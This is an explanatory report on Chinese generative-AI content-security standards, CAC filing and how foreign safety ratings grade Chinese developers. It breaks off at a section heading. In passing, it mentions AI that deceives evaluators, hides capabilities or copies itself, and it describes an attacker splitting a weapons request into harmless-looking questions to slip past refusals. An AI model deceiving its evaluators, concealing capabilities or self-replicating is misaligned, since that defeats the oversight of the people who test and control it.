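# Content Security and Ideological Compliance in Safety Ratings of Chinese AI Developers

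## What does "AI safety" mean in Chinese regulation, and why does it trouble raters?

An AI safety rating is a published comparison in which an outside organisation grades developers on how well they guard against harm from their AI systems. Some of these developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese and work under rules that define safety largely by what an AI service tells the public. The service must not produce pornography or slander, or incite anyone to overthrow the socialist system. Raters outside China tend to worry more about very large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A Chinese firm can therefore put much effort into work that its government counts as safety, and foreign raters must decide how much credit, if any, that work deserves.

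### One Chinese word for safety and security

Part of the trouble is that the Chinese word ānquán (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard for assessing generative AI services, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). In a footnote, the translators explain that they use "safety" in most places because the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, whereas "security" would suggest deliberate abuse or sabotage. But the standard's own English title begins "Basic security requirements".

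CSET uses "safety assessment" for what is a "security assessment" in the English text of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the main Chinese regulation on generative AI. Neither translation is wrong, but a reader who meets both could easily take them for two procedures. CSET's dividing line between "safety" and "security" also differs from the usage of people who work on the most advanced models, who usually put deliberate misuse under "safety". The English label on a Chinese document is therefore a poor guide to its subject, and a rater has to check which risks the drafters had in mind.

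### Content security and the core socialist values

Most of those risks concern what a service might say. Content security is the Chinese regulatory aim of keeping illegal, harmful or politically unacceptable material out of training data and outputs, and it long predates chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, first became prominent in 2013 with a crackdown on social media. *Translation* (Creemers, 2018), an English version of a later set of CAC rules with a short foreword, treats the power of online services to destabilise public opinion or mobilise the public as a key element of the government's idea of cybersecurity. Some Chinese scholars take a similar view. *Holistic Intelligent Governance of Online Information Content Ecosystem Security Risks* (Zhou and Zhang, 2023) classes the risks of online content among the threats to "overall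 national security".

Regulators call the unwanted material "illegal and unhealthy information" (违法不良信息). The term goes back to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), which the CAC wrote for websites and platforms. Article 6 lists eleven kinds of illegal information, including subversion of state power, harm to the honour or interests of the state, distortion of the deeds of "heroes and martyrs", terrorism, breaches of state religious policy, rumours that disturb the social order, obscenity, and slander. Article 7 adds nine kinds that are merely unhealthy (also translated as "adverse"), such as exaggerated headlines, gossip, improper comment on disasters, gore, and kitsch. Each list ends with a catch-all, so officials can extend it without rewriting it.

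The Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, extended this approach to generative AI. The first of Article 4's five clauses requires providers to uphold the core socialist values, an official list of values that the state promotes across public life, and to keep out content that the law prohibits. The other four clauses would be familiar to regulators in the EU or California. They require providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and commercial ethics, respect other people's rights (including privacy and reputation), and make their services more transparent and accurate.

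For the engineer who has to comply, the core socialist values are less a creed than a heading. Appendix A of the standard itself, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has 31 "safety risks" in five groups, which follow the five clauses of Article 4 fairly closely. The first group, content that violates the core socialist values, has eight entries:

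- incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and the national interest, and harming the national image
- incitement of separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promotion of terrorism or extremism
- promotion of ethnic hatred
- promotion of violence, obscenity or pornography
- dissemination of false and harmful information
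- any other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit

The eight entries list kinds of content to block, without explaining what upholding a value would involve. Some are more political than others. Developers in most countries try to stop their models from promoting terrorism, but few outside China would think of protecting the national image, and the standard puts both under one heading. Nine entries on discrimination follow, then five on commercial violations and seven on the rights of others. In the standard, "illegal and unhealthy information" mainly refers to these 29 entries. The last two of the 31 concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

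CSET's translators noticed the same mixture in the standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued as technical guidance. In a headnote, they describe some of the risks it covers, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, as widely recognised internationally, and other parts, such as its guidance on questions about China's political system and history, as specific to a tightly censored internet.

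### Whom the Measures cover

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Under Article 22, service providers include those that let other firms build on their models through a programming interface. The Measures do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. Providers must train their models on lawful data and improve the data's quality, but these duties also apply only when the public has access to the service. A model that a laboratory trains and runs only for its own staff is not covered, however capable it is.

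Within this scope, Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, a step known as filing, which the assessment supports. This category comes from the CAC's 2018 rules, which Creemers translated. It covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streams and any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could incite them "to engage in specific activities". The same rules require a firm assessing itself to examine its technical measures against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". In English-language AI safety, "loss of control" commonly refers to losing control of an AI system, while the 2018 rules are concerned with losing control of the public.

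The official reasons for the Interim Measures support the same conclusion. In a question-and-answer text, available as the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, officials said generative AI had brought problems of false information, infringement of personal-information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination. They also quoted Xi Jinping on the need to take artificial general intelligence seriously and guard against risks, without specifying which risks.

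### What frontier-safety work usually means by safety

People who work on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, use "safety" differently. Their main concern is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm. This could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. It could also come from loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. To judge how near either danger is, developers test for dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do if a determined user got past its safeguards or if the model itself acted against its developers' intentions. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story on one rating published by NDTV, covers both dangers. It emphasizes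 "existential" threats from human-level AI and includes misuse for cyberattacks among the other risks.

For catastrophic risk, the size of the harm an output could lead to matters more than whether the output is lawful. A chatbot that never produces anything a censor would object to might still be able to help a competent attacker. Another chatbot's answers might be rude, biased and full of errors without posing a danger to large numbers of people.

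The contrast is one of emphasis. Frontier developers outside China also filter hate speech and sexual material, and usually call that safety too. In a clause of its 2024 document, TC260 asks providers to watch for AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that a more recent national governance framework also contains a warning about models that deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. But the 2025 standard does not list any of these dangers separately among its 31 risks.

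### How a rating turns practice into a grade

A rater scores developers using a rubric made up of domains, indicators and grading rules. Domains are broad subjects, and each contains indicators, which are narrower questions such as whether a firm tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release. The rater gathers evidence on each indicator, reviewers use that evidence to grade each domain, and the rater combines the grades into an overall mark.

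The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The domains in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Letter grades correspond to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

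Ratings depend heavily on what reviewers can see. Axios describes the evidence as largely public policies, research and company disclosures, supplemented by a survey. Chinese firms publish little of this. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies from 2021 to mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to a Reuters report relayed by Arab48. SemiAnalysis cautioned that the absence of published results does not prove that a model wasn't tested. Chinese providers also assess themselves for the authorities, but officials who take part in assessments and inspections must keep commercial secrets confidential, so a foreign reviewer cannot count on seeing the details.

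The wording of an indicator matters just as much. SemiAnalysis counted a release if its developer had published a definite finding on harmful outputs, bypassed safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. That rule is sensible for measuring disclosure, but under it a refusal rate for politically sensitive questions could count as a safety result, just as a test for help with weapons would. A rubric with similarly broad indicators would have the same problem.

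### One classifier, two uses

Suppose a Chinese firm trains a classifier, a model that assigns text to one or more categories, to screen messages between its users and its chatbot. One user asks how to make a nerve agent, and another asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989, when the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. The classifier flags both messages, and both users get the same refusal.

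The firm is invented, but its design is plausible. Under the standard, classification models are to cover all 31 risks, whether political or not, and an answer is acceptable only if it contains none of them. The standard does not require a firm to build separate tools for dangerous requests and unwelcome history. Frontier-safety researchers want developers to produce the first refusal in the example, but the second is political censorship, meaning content control that suppresses or slants political, historical or religious information to suit a government. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, call the Chinese system "censorship by design". They compared China with the United States, the European Union, Brazil, South Korea and India, and ranked it last on policies that protect free expression in AI.

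The rater can treat the classifier in three ways. It can raise the firm's grade because the firm has built and runs a working safeguard. It can write its indicators so that compliance with content rules doesn't affect the grade. Or it can lower the grade because it considers political censorship a harm that the developer does to its users.

All three treat the classifier as a single item. Testers with access to the chatbot could separate its two uses by sending both kinds of question and entering the refusal of the nerve-agent recipe and the refusal of the history question separately in the rubric. A reviewer who has only a single compliance figure for all 31 risks could not tell the two uses apart.

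## What must a Chinese developer do to pass a content-security assessment?

Before a firm can open a chatbot to the mainland public, it must calculate pass rates for its training data and for its model's answers and refusals. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025) sets the rates and the test methods. It keeps nearly all the numbers from TC260-003, its 2024 predecessor, but changes several of the accompanying rules.

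### Collecting and cleaning the data

Before collecting data, the developer takes a random sample from each source, which can be a website, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. It checks the sample for the 29 kinds of "illegal and unhealthy information" in the standard. If more than 5% of the sample contains any, the developer may not collect data from that source. It repeats the check after collection and may not train on data from a source that now exceeds 5%. Developers who use foreign data, including data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard gives no ratio.

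A forum with a lot of frank writing about June 1989 could fail the 5% test, as a pornographic site would. TC260-003 also barred training on any information that Chinese cybersecurity laws or policies require firms to block. The 2025 standard has no such clause, though its filters would presumably catch much of the same material.

A source can pass with 4% bad material, so the developer must still filter everything it has collected, using keywords, classifiers and human checks. An assessor then tests the filtered data, separately for text, images, audio and video. People check at least 4,000 random items of each type, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% must be clean. The software test isn't necessarily harder to pass, since software can miss things that a person would notice.

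### Annotation and training

Next, people label examples for the model to learn from. The standard separates functional annotation, which teaches the model to carry out tasks, from safety annotation, which teaches it to give safer answers. Annotators must be trained in the relevant laws and pass an assessment before they start, and nobody may review their own labels. The firm spot-checks functional data, relabeling the batch if it finds an inaccuracy and discarding it if it finds illegal and unhealthy information. A reviewer must approve every item of safety data. TC260-003 required annotation rules for all 31 risks, whereas the 2025 standard only recommends them.

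During training, the developer must treat safety as one of the main measures of the quality of the model's answers. The drafters suggest improving safety by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on the safety data, or by collecting questions that provoke risky answers, using them to improve the model, and testing it again. The standard does not exclude the questions used for this tuning from the final assessment, so a high pass rate may partly reflect training on the same questions.

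Some duties at this stage have no ideological content. Developers must audit their code and open-source components for vulnerabilities, inspect the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that make it misbehave), and separate the training environment from the live service. Security engineers in any country would consider these good practice, and a rater could credit them without taking a position on censorship.

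### The 2,000-question test

To test the model's answers, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions in every language and medium that the service supports, and updates it at least once a month. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions for a test marked by people and at least 1,000 for a test marked by keywords and classifiers. In both tests, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Each failure counts the same, whether the answer promotes terrorism or insults an occupation.

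The 90% applies to what the standard calls "original content", meaning the model's output before any other processing. A firm therefore can't pass by relying only on an outside filter. Some of the control has to be inside the model, and it will remain there if the firm publishes the weights.

Each risk in the first two groups also needs at least 50 questions, and each risk in the other three needs at least 20. The standard doesn't sort the risks by how political they are, so the last column below involves some judgement.

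| Group | Risks | Minimum questions | Political or ordinary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values (8) | Subversion; national security, interest and image; separatism and social stability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity and pornography; false and harmful information; other prohibited content | 400 | 3 political, 3 mixed, 2 ordinary |
| Discrimination (9) | Ethnicity; belief; nationality; region; gender; age; occupation; health; other | 450 | Ordinary |
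| Commercial violations (5) | Intellectual property; business ethics; trade secrets; monopoly and unfair competition; other | 100 | Ordinary |
| Rights of others (7) | Physical and mental health; likeness; reputation; honour; privacy; personal information; other | 140 | Ordinary |
| Sensitive services (2) | Inaccurate content; unreliable content | 40 | Ordinary |
| Total (31) | | 1,130 | 3 political, 3 mixed, 25 ordinary |

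The first three risks in the table are political, and three others are partly political. "Extremism" can cover terrorist propaganda, but also peaceful dissent or religious practice. "False and harmful information" could be a fake cure for cancer or a true report that officials deny. "Other prohibited content" is a catch-all that includes some political material. Even an ordinary entry can serve a political purpose, as when a ban on defamation protects an official from criticism.

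The quotas fix the topics of 1,130 of the 2,000 questions (17 × 50 plus 14 × 20), and the developer chooses the other 870. Core socialist values must have at least 400 questions, or 20% of the smallest permitted bank, which is fewer than discrimination must have. The three plainly political risks must have at least 150, or 7.5%. A developer that used all 870 spare questions on those three risks would have 1,020 political questions, or 51%, and would still comply. The banks are not public, so an outsider can't tell where a given firm falls between 7.5% and 51%.

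A 90% pass rate is weak evidence of whether a model handles any one kind of question as the regulator would like, or of whether it poses any one kind of danger. Suppose political questions make up only 7.5% of a firm's bank, the minimum. A random draw of 1,000 questions would include about 75 of them, and a model that failed all 75 but passed everything else would score 92.5%, above the threshold. The same is true of any other subject that makes up less than a tenth of the bank.

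On a literal reading, a model could pass much of this test simply by declining to answer. A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, except perhaps where an unhelpful answer counts as "unreliable".

### What the model must refuse and what it must answer

Two more banks of at least 500 questions each address both problems. One holds questions that the model must refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, or at least 340 in all. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from this bank, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them, so it may answer no more than 15 in 300. The three political risks have at least 60 questions, or 12% of the smallest permitted bank, so a draw of 300 from that bank would include about 36. A model that answered all 36 could refuse no more than 88% of the questions and would fail. Political questions therefore affect the result more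 here than in the larger test.

The other bank holds questions that the model must not refuse. The standard lists nine subjects to do with China (its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history, and heroic martyrs) and four more general ones (gender, age, occupation, and health). Each needs at least 20 questions, so at least 180 of the 500 questions are about China. The assessor again draws at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. A chatbot that avoided all nine Chinese subjects out of caution would fail, because with the minimum quotas it would refuse about 108 questions in 300, or 36%.

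The model has to discuss China's political system and history without harming the national image or undermining social stability, because those risks apply to every answer. Developers must also bring answers closer to "mainstream perception". This creates pressure to give guided answers as well as to stay silent. TC260-003 more explicitly told providers to check users' input in every conversation to guide the model towards ["positive" content]. The drafters dropped that wording in 2025 but kept the questions that create the pressure.

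An exception applies to specialised models. A firm whose chatbot only gives tax advice can leave history out of its must-answer questions, but it must then list history among the subjects the chatbot refuses. Those refusals may reflect the product's narrow purpose, so a foreign tester could be wrong to count them as censorship.

Tests of Chinese chatbots have found that they sometimes refuse political questions and sometimes answer with the official account. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three chatbots in simplified Chinese, from accounts set to New York. Asked to compare "Chinese-style democracy" with Western systems, all three repeated the Communist Party's account. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, asked several chatbots about protests in the city of Jiangyou in August 2025, which police had put down violently. Models from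 Zhipu and Moonshot refused immediately. DeepSeek's model began an answer, which then vanished from the screen. When the researchers entered the phrase "Jiangyou police beat people", Baidu's Ernie produced what looked like a pre-written notice that called the claim inaccurate and warned against spreading unverified information. The 2025 standard was not yet in effect, but TC260-003 already contained the same two question banks.

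### Keywords and users

Ernie's answer probably depended on more than training, since the protests were only days old. Developers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The standard requires at least 200 terms for each of the eight core-socialist-values risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500 terms, including 600 for the three political risks, and leave the other 7,500 to the developer.

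Weekly keyword updates let a firm respond to news that its model never saw in training. China Media Project notes that this works only while the developer controls the service. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer gets neither the news nor the new keywords. The lists also seem to differ between firms. ByteDance's Doubao gave some information about the bullying case that had set off the protests, along with a warning to change the subject. Internet users had begun to write "soy sauce" in place of "Jiangyou" because the two sound alike in Chinese. Ernie and Moonshot's Kimi recognized the substitution and answered, while DeepSeek still refused.

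Providers must also screen user input with keywords and classifiers. Under TC260-003, a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row, or five times in a day, faced suspension or a similar measure. The 2025 standard lets each provider set and announce its own limit. A foreign safety tester who sent a long series of forbidden prompts through an ordinary account could therefore lose access partway through. The 2025 standard also calls for enough human monitors for the size of the service, and these monitors must keep up with national policy.

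### How binding the standard is, and who wrote it

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, not mandatory, and the numbers in this one differ in status. The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% rate for answers are in the main text, among the things providers "shall" do. The 96% and 98% data checks, the refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks are in Appendix B, which is only "for reference", as is the list of risks in Appendix A. In TC260-003, the list of risks and the refusal rates were both part of the requirements. The sizes of the keyword library and question banks were already recommendations in TC260-003, whose Chinese original uses 宜 ("should") for them and 应 ("shall") for the pass rates.

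The drafters softened some of the rules on paper, but the standard still matters in practice because officials need some way to judge whether a service complies with the binding Interim Measures. The drafters' introduction describes it as support for filing, testing and evaluation, and the authorities may use it as a reference. TC260-003 made the link to filing more explicit by telling firms to assess themselves against it when they filed and to submit the report. It also let firms use different measures if they could prove that these had the same effect. CSET's translators doubt how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese firms release new models.

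Many of the firms under assessment helped to write the test. The drafting organisations include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI, alongside universities, the national cybersecurity emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Zhipu is on the 2024 list of drafters but not the 2025 one. Being on the list shows that a firm knows the content rules well, but a rater should be wary of any firm that presents it as evidence of work on catastrophic risk, which it is not.

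### Filing with the CAC

TC260-003 let a provider assess itself or hire an agency to do it. A provider that assessed itself needed signatures from its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. The authorities then carry out their own tests.

Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, gives the fullest account of this second stage. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, and interviewed several Chinese lawyers who guided firms through filing between April and June 2024. They described two procedures. The older one, algorithm registration, dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and is largely a formality. Public generative AI services then face a much harder procedure, for which the firm submits five attachments:

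- the safety self-assessment
- the user agreement
- the data annotation rules
- the list of blocked keywords
- the test questions

The firm also gives the provincial CAC office test accounts so officials can try the model before launch. If they don't like its behaviour, the firm fine-tunes it and they test it again, until they are satisfied. One lawyer said a firm can't really fail, though it can get stuck. Some lawyers had heard that the CAC has outside agencies do the testing. No official list of the testers' questions is available, but all the insiders agreed that content security comes first.

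Angela Huyue Zhang has described this procedure as registration, because many firms only file their assessments with a local CAC office. Matt Sheehan considers it closer to a licence, since officials can withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. The evidence in Bit Wise's article supports Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots, though the lawyers contradicted each other on some details and said the procedure kept changing.

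Press reports from the same period are consistent with the lawyers' account. In July 2024, the Financial Times interviewed an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, in an article quoted at length in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. The employee said a CAC team audited the company in a conference room at its office. The company failed the first time without a clear reason, asked its peers what to change, and passed on the second attempt, a process that took months. The newspaper also reported a 5% limit on refusals, but in the text of TC260-003 this limit applies only to the must-answer questions.

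In practice, question banks appear to be far larger than the standard's minimum of 2,000. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024), firms had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline. About half of these were on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, while the quotas guarantee the three political risks only 12% of the must-refuse bank. The Journal relied on unnamed sources and its figures are two years old, but they suggest that the test is much more political in practice than the quotas require.

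Many vendors sell help with passing the assessment. Online vendors quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare the documents for a generative AI service when a ChinaTalk writer posed as a student founder for *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. The safety report alone is more than 100 pages long, and ChinaTalk estimates that the review takes two to five months. These costs are small for Alibaba but could hurt a start-up. Many local governments offer subsidies, but only firms that have filed can apply. RealAI, NetEase and Baidu, which sell safety services of this kind, all helped draft the 2025 standard.

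Most firms that persist seem to pass, though the authorities publish only successful applications. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications had completed a simpler registration for products that call a model already filed. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 more filings for January and February 2026, and its notice for March and April adds 72, bringing the total to 868. ChinaTalk's figure of more than 6,000 presumably includes the older algorithm registry.

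### Penalties and the changes of 2026

The most serious sanction for a firm that wants to launch a chatbot may be delay, because the CAC can keep the product off the market until it is satisfied. Penalties for services already running can be fairly mild. In April 2026, regulators punished three platforms for failing to label AI-generated content, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The measures included inquiries, correction orders and warnings, and the individuals responsible also faced penalties.

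The CAC also runs campaigns, one of which dealt with more than 3,500 AI products between April and June 2025, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). A four-month campaign that began on 30 April 2026 targeted disinformation, harm to minors, distortion of classic literature and low-grade "digital swill". Officials would also check whether large models were properly filed and had working safety reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). By early July the authorities had removed more than 14,000 illegal AI products, six million posts and nine open-source datasets, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). The rise from 3,500 to 14,000 may reflect stricter enforcement, a larger market or a different way of counting.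 Some officials fear too much regulation would hold the industry back, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025).

Regulators also extended the system to new kinds of product in 2026. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) counts rules on human-like AI companions as the latest addition to a framework that began with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The companion rules took effect in July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), and in the same month the CAC announced the filing of seven AI services that run on the phone. The 2025 standard already requires such services to check the model's output against a keyword library on the device, update the library whenever the phone is online, and keep safety logs. Merits & Tree also reports that China's main planning agency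 intends to speed up work on a general AI law, which could give parts of this system a firmer legal basis.

The campaign's July results involve several firms that foreign raters are likely to assess. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax (under its Chinese name, Xiyu) and DeepSeek in connection with the investigation. Being named doesn't establish that a firm broke a rule, so a rater would need the CAC's specific finding before counting the mention for or against the firm.

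## Do Chinese rules and companies address catastrophic risk?

Chinese officials address catastrophic risk in technical guidance, a local draft standard and a national policy framework, but none of these texts binds developers as the content rules do. Companies have also made promises, but DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba have published almost nothing about whether their models could help someone cause mass harm.

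### One sentence in the 2024 guidance

TC260-003, the February 2024 guidance, addresses catastrophic risk in a single sentence that covers both misuse and loss of control. It requires providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on dangers such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

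The guidance mentions long-term risks in its general provisions, in a paragraph about safety work that providers must do "on their own" in addition to the basic requirements. It provides 31 risks, question banks and pass rates for content, but no test or threshold for long-term risks. Its chapter on assessment has sections on training data, generated content and refusals, but none on dangerous capabilities. A firm could therefore meet every number in the guidance without checking whether its model could help with a weapon. An official could still have asked about this during filing, but would have had no agreed measure for judging the answer.

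### What the 2025 standard leaves out

The main text and appendices of the 2025 standard from the Standardization Administration of China never mention biological or chemical weapons, malware, or AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves.

Some of the standard's provisions come close to addressing catastrophic risk. Developers must check their models for backdoors and monitor inputs for adversarial attacks, which makes the models harder to hijack. Services for critical infrastructure need protection that fits the level of risk. The model must also refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, which would usually include a request for help with a nerve agent. But a careful attacker might split that request into a dozen questions that each look like ordinary chemistry, and the standard requires the model to answer any question that isn't obviously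 extreme or obviously inviting illegal content.

Of the 31 risks, the closest match for instructions for making weapons is the catch-all for other content that the law prohibits. A developer must write at least 50 test questions for that entry and at least 20 more for the bank of questions that the model must refuse. The developer chooses the subjects, so it could comply with 70 questions about illegal gambling. Self-replication fits even less well, because the 31 risks mostly describe content, while self-replication is an action that a model could take without producing prohibited content, for example by copying itself to another server.

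The drafters did not explain the omission. They may have thought that a vague duty to pay attention didn't belong in a standard built around tests, or expected another document to cover the subject. Officials were still interested in catastrophic risk, as a new policy document dealt with it at much greater length less than five months after the standard came out.

### Framework 2.0

That document is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, which the Future of Life Institute summarised for the reviewers of its AI Safety Index. One of the framework's principles is to "strictly prevent" a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival and to keep AI under human control at all times. Another article covers knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework calls for special safeguards where people use AI in those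 fields, and for developers to test regularly whether their models could get out of control. It also recommends regular safety evaluations, with the objectives and scope of each set beforehand.

In English translations of Chinese documents, "loss of control" can mean three things. In the principle about humanity's survival, it means that people can no longer control an AI system. In the article on weapons, it means losing control of dangerous knowledge, which might then reach people who could not otherwise have obtained it. In the CAC's 2018 rules, it means losing control of the public. A rater who searched for the phrase could find all three, but only the first two concern catastrophic risk.

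Framework 2.0 is policy guidance and creates no legal duties. Officials can still use such guidance to steer firms, because firms that follow it have a better chance of subsidies, tax incentives, pilot projects and government contracts. Binding law carries much heavier penalties, including fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and loss of a licence. A firm with a small compliance team would therefore have good reason to deal with the content rules first.

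Senior leaders have made similar statements. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that technology must remain a tool that humans control. The Institute also lists an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping called for an "independent, controllable" system of AI software and hardware. The speech is weaker evidence because Xi was talking about high-end chips and other core technologies, so "controllable" probably meant that China should not depend on foreign suppliers.

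### The Shanghai draft and the gap in national rules

A draft standard from Shanghai comes closer to an actual test. It covers safety evaluations of large models that handle several media, such as text and images. According to the Future of Life Institute, one article lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement as high-risk capabilities. The list is nearly the same as the one in the 2024 guidance. But the article that tells developers what to evaluate covers only cyberattacks, so a developer could meet its requirements without testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. The required tests measure how far a model helps with malicious code, phishing emails, password cracking, exploiting software vulnerabilities, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access).

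The procedure is more thorough. The developer sets up an evaluation committee, decides what to test, carries out the tests and writes a report. The report must document the methods, analyse how often the tests missed a danger or raised a false alarm, and suggest specific improvements. If the developer published the report, a rater would learn far more from it than from a certificate of compliance.

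The draft is not binding, and the final version would only be a recommended standard. It is uncertain whether the standard would apply outside Shanghai, and the three firms are based in Zhejiang province (DeepSeek and Alibaba) and Beijing (Z.ai). A 2022 Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk AI applications, but it doesn't specify which risks to assess and doesn't apply to the three firms' models. A recommended national standard for testing language models' alignment, or how well their behaviour matches what people intend, is still under review.

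Based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Institute concluded that no binding national regulation or standard, mandatory or recommended, explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or defines how to assess them. The texts of the two content standards support this conclusion. Officials could still use the catch-all for illegal content against a chatbot that gave out weapons instructions, but that would punish a bad answer without requiring the developer to find out what its model can do.

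### What the companies have promised

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all signed the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments, which date from December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, published them and updated them in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute quotes or summarises several of the promises:

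- define "realistic" baselines for safety risks
- evaluate models for safety and reliability, especially in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law
- run regular penetration tests, which simulate attacks on the firm's own systems
- tell the public about models' capabilities, limits and potential risks
- strengthen the assessment of AI misuse in "frontier fields" and prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios

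Only the promise on misuse comes close to addressing catastrophic risk, and it is vague, since "frontier fields" could mean biology, finance or robotics. A firm could satisfy the promise on evaluation by checking that its model gives sound legal advice. The promise on transparency is more useful to a rater because anyone can compare it with what the firm has published.

Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, also signed the more demanding Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Signatories agree to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also agree to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as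 governments and academics play in assessing the risks.

By June 2026, Z.ai still had no public safety framework, where a developer would set out such thresholds. Neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba. But the French developer Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments like Z.ai, had no framework either. A signature shows what a firm was willing to promise in public, and raters would be unwise to treat it as evidence of testing.

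### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

A refusal can count as a pass in the Chinese content assessment, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it hides what the model can do. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to decline harmful requests. They may also give it software tools and extra time to reason. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation.

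The Future of Life Institute describes how the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic tested the models it reviewed. In one test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI asked three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols that experts had written down. Twelve scientists with doctorates answered the questions for comparison, and a scientist at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Such a comparison helps a developer judge whether the model could supply expertise that an attacker lacks.

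Test results should affect what the developer does. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7, and also tested it on long virology tasks. It could not confidently rule out that the model would give significant help with known biological or chemical weapons, so it kept stronger safeguards in place. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. These judgements are public, so outsiders can dispute them.

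### What DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have disclosed

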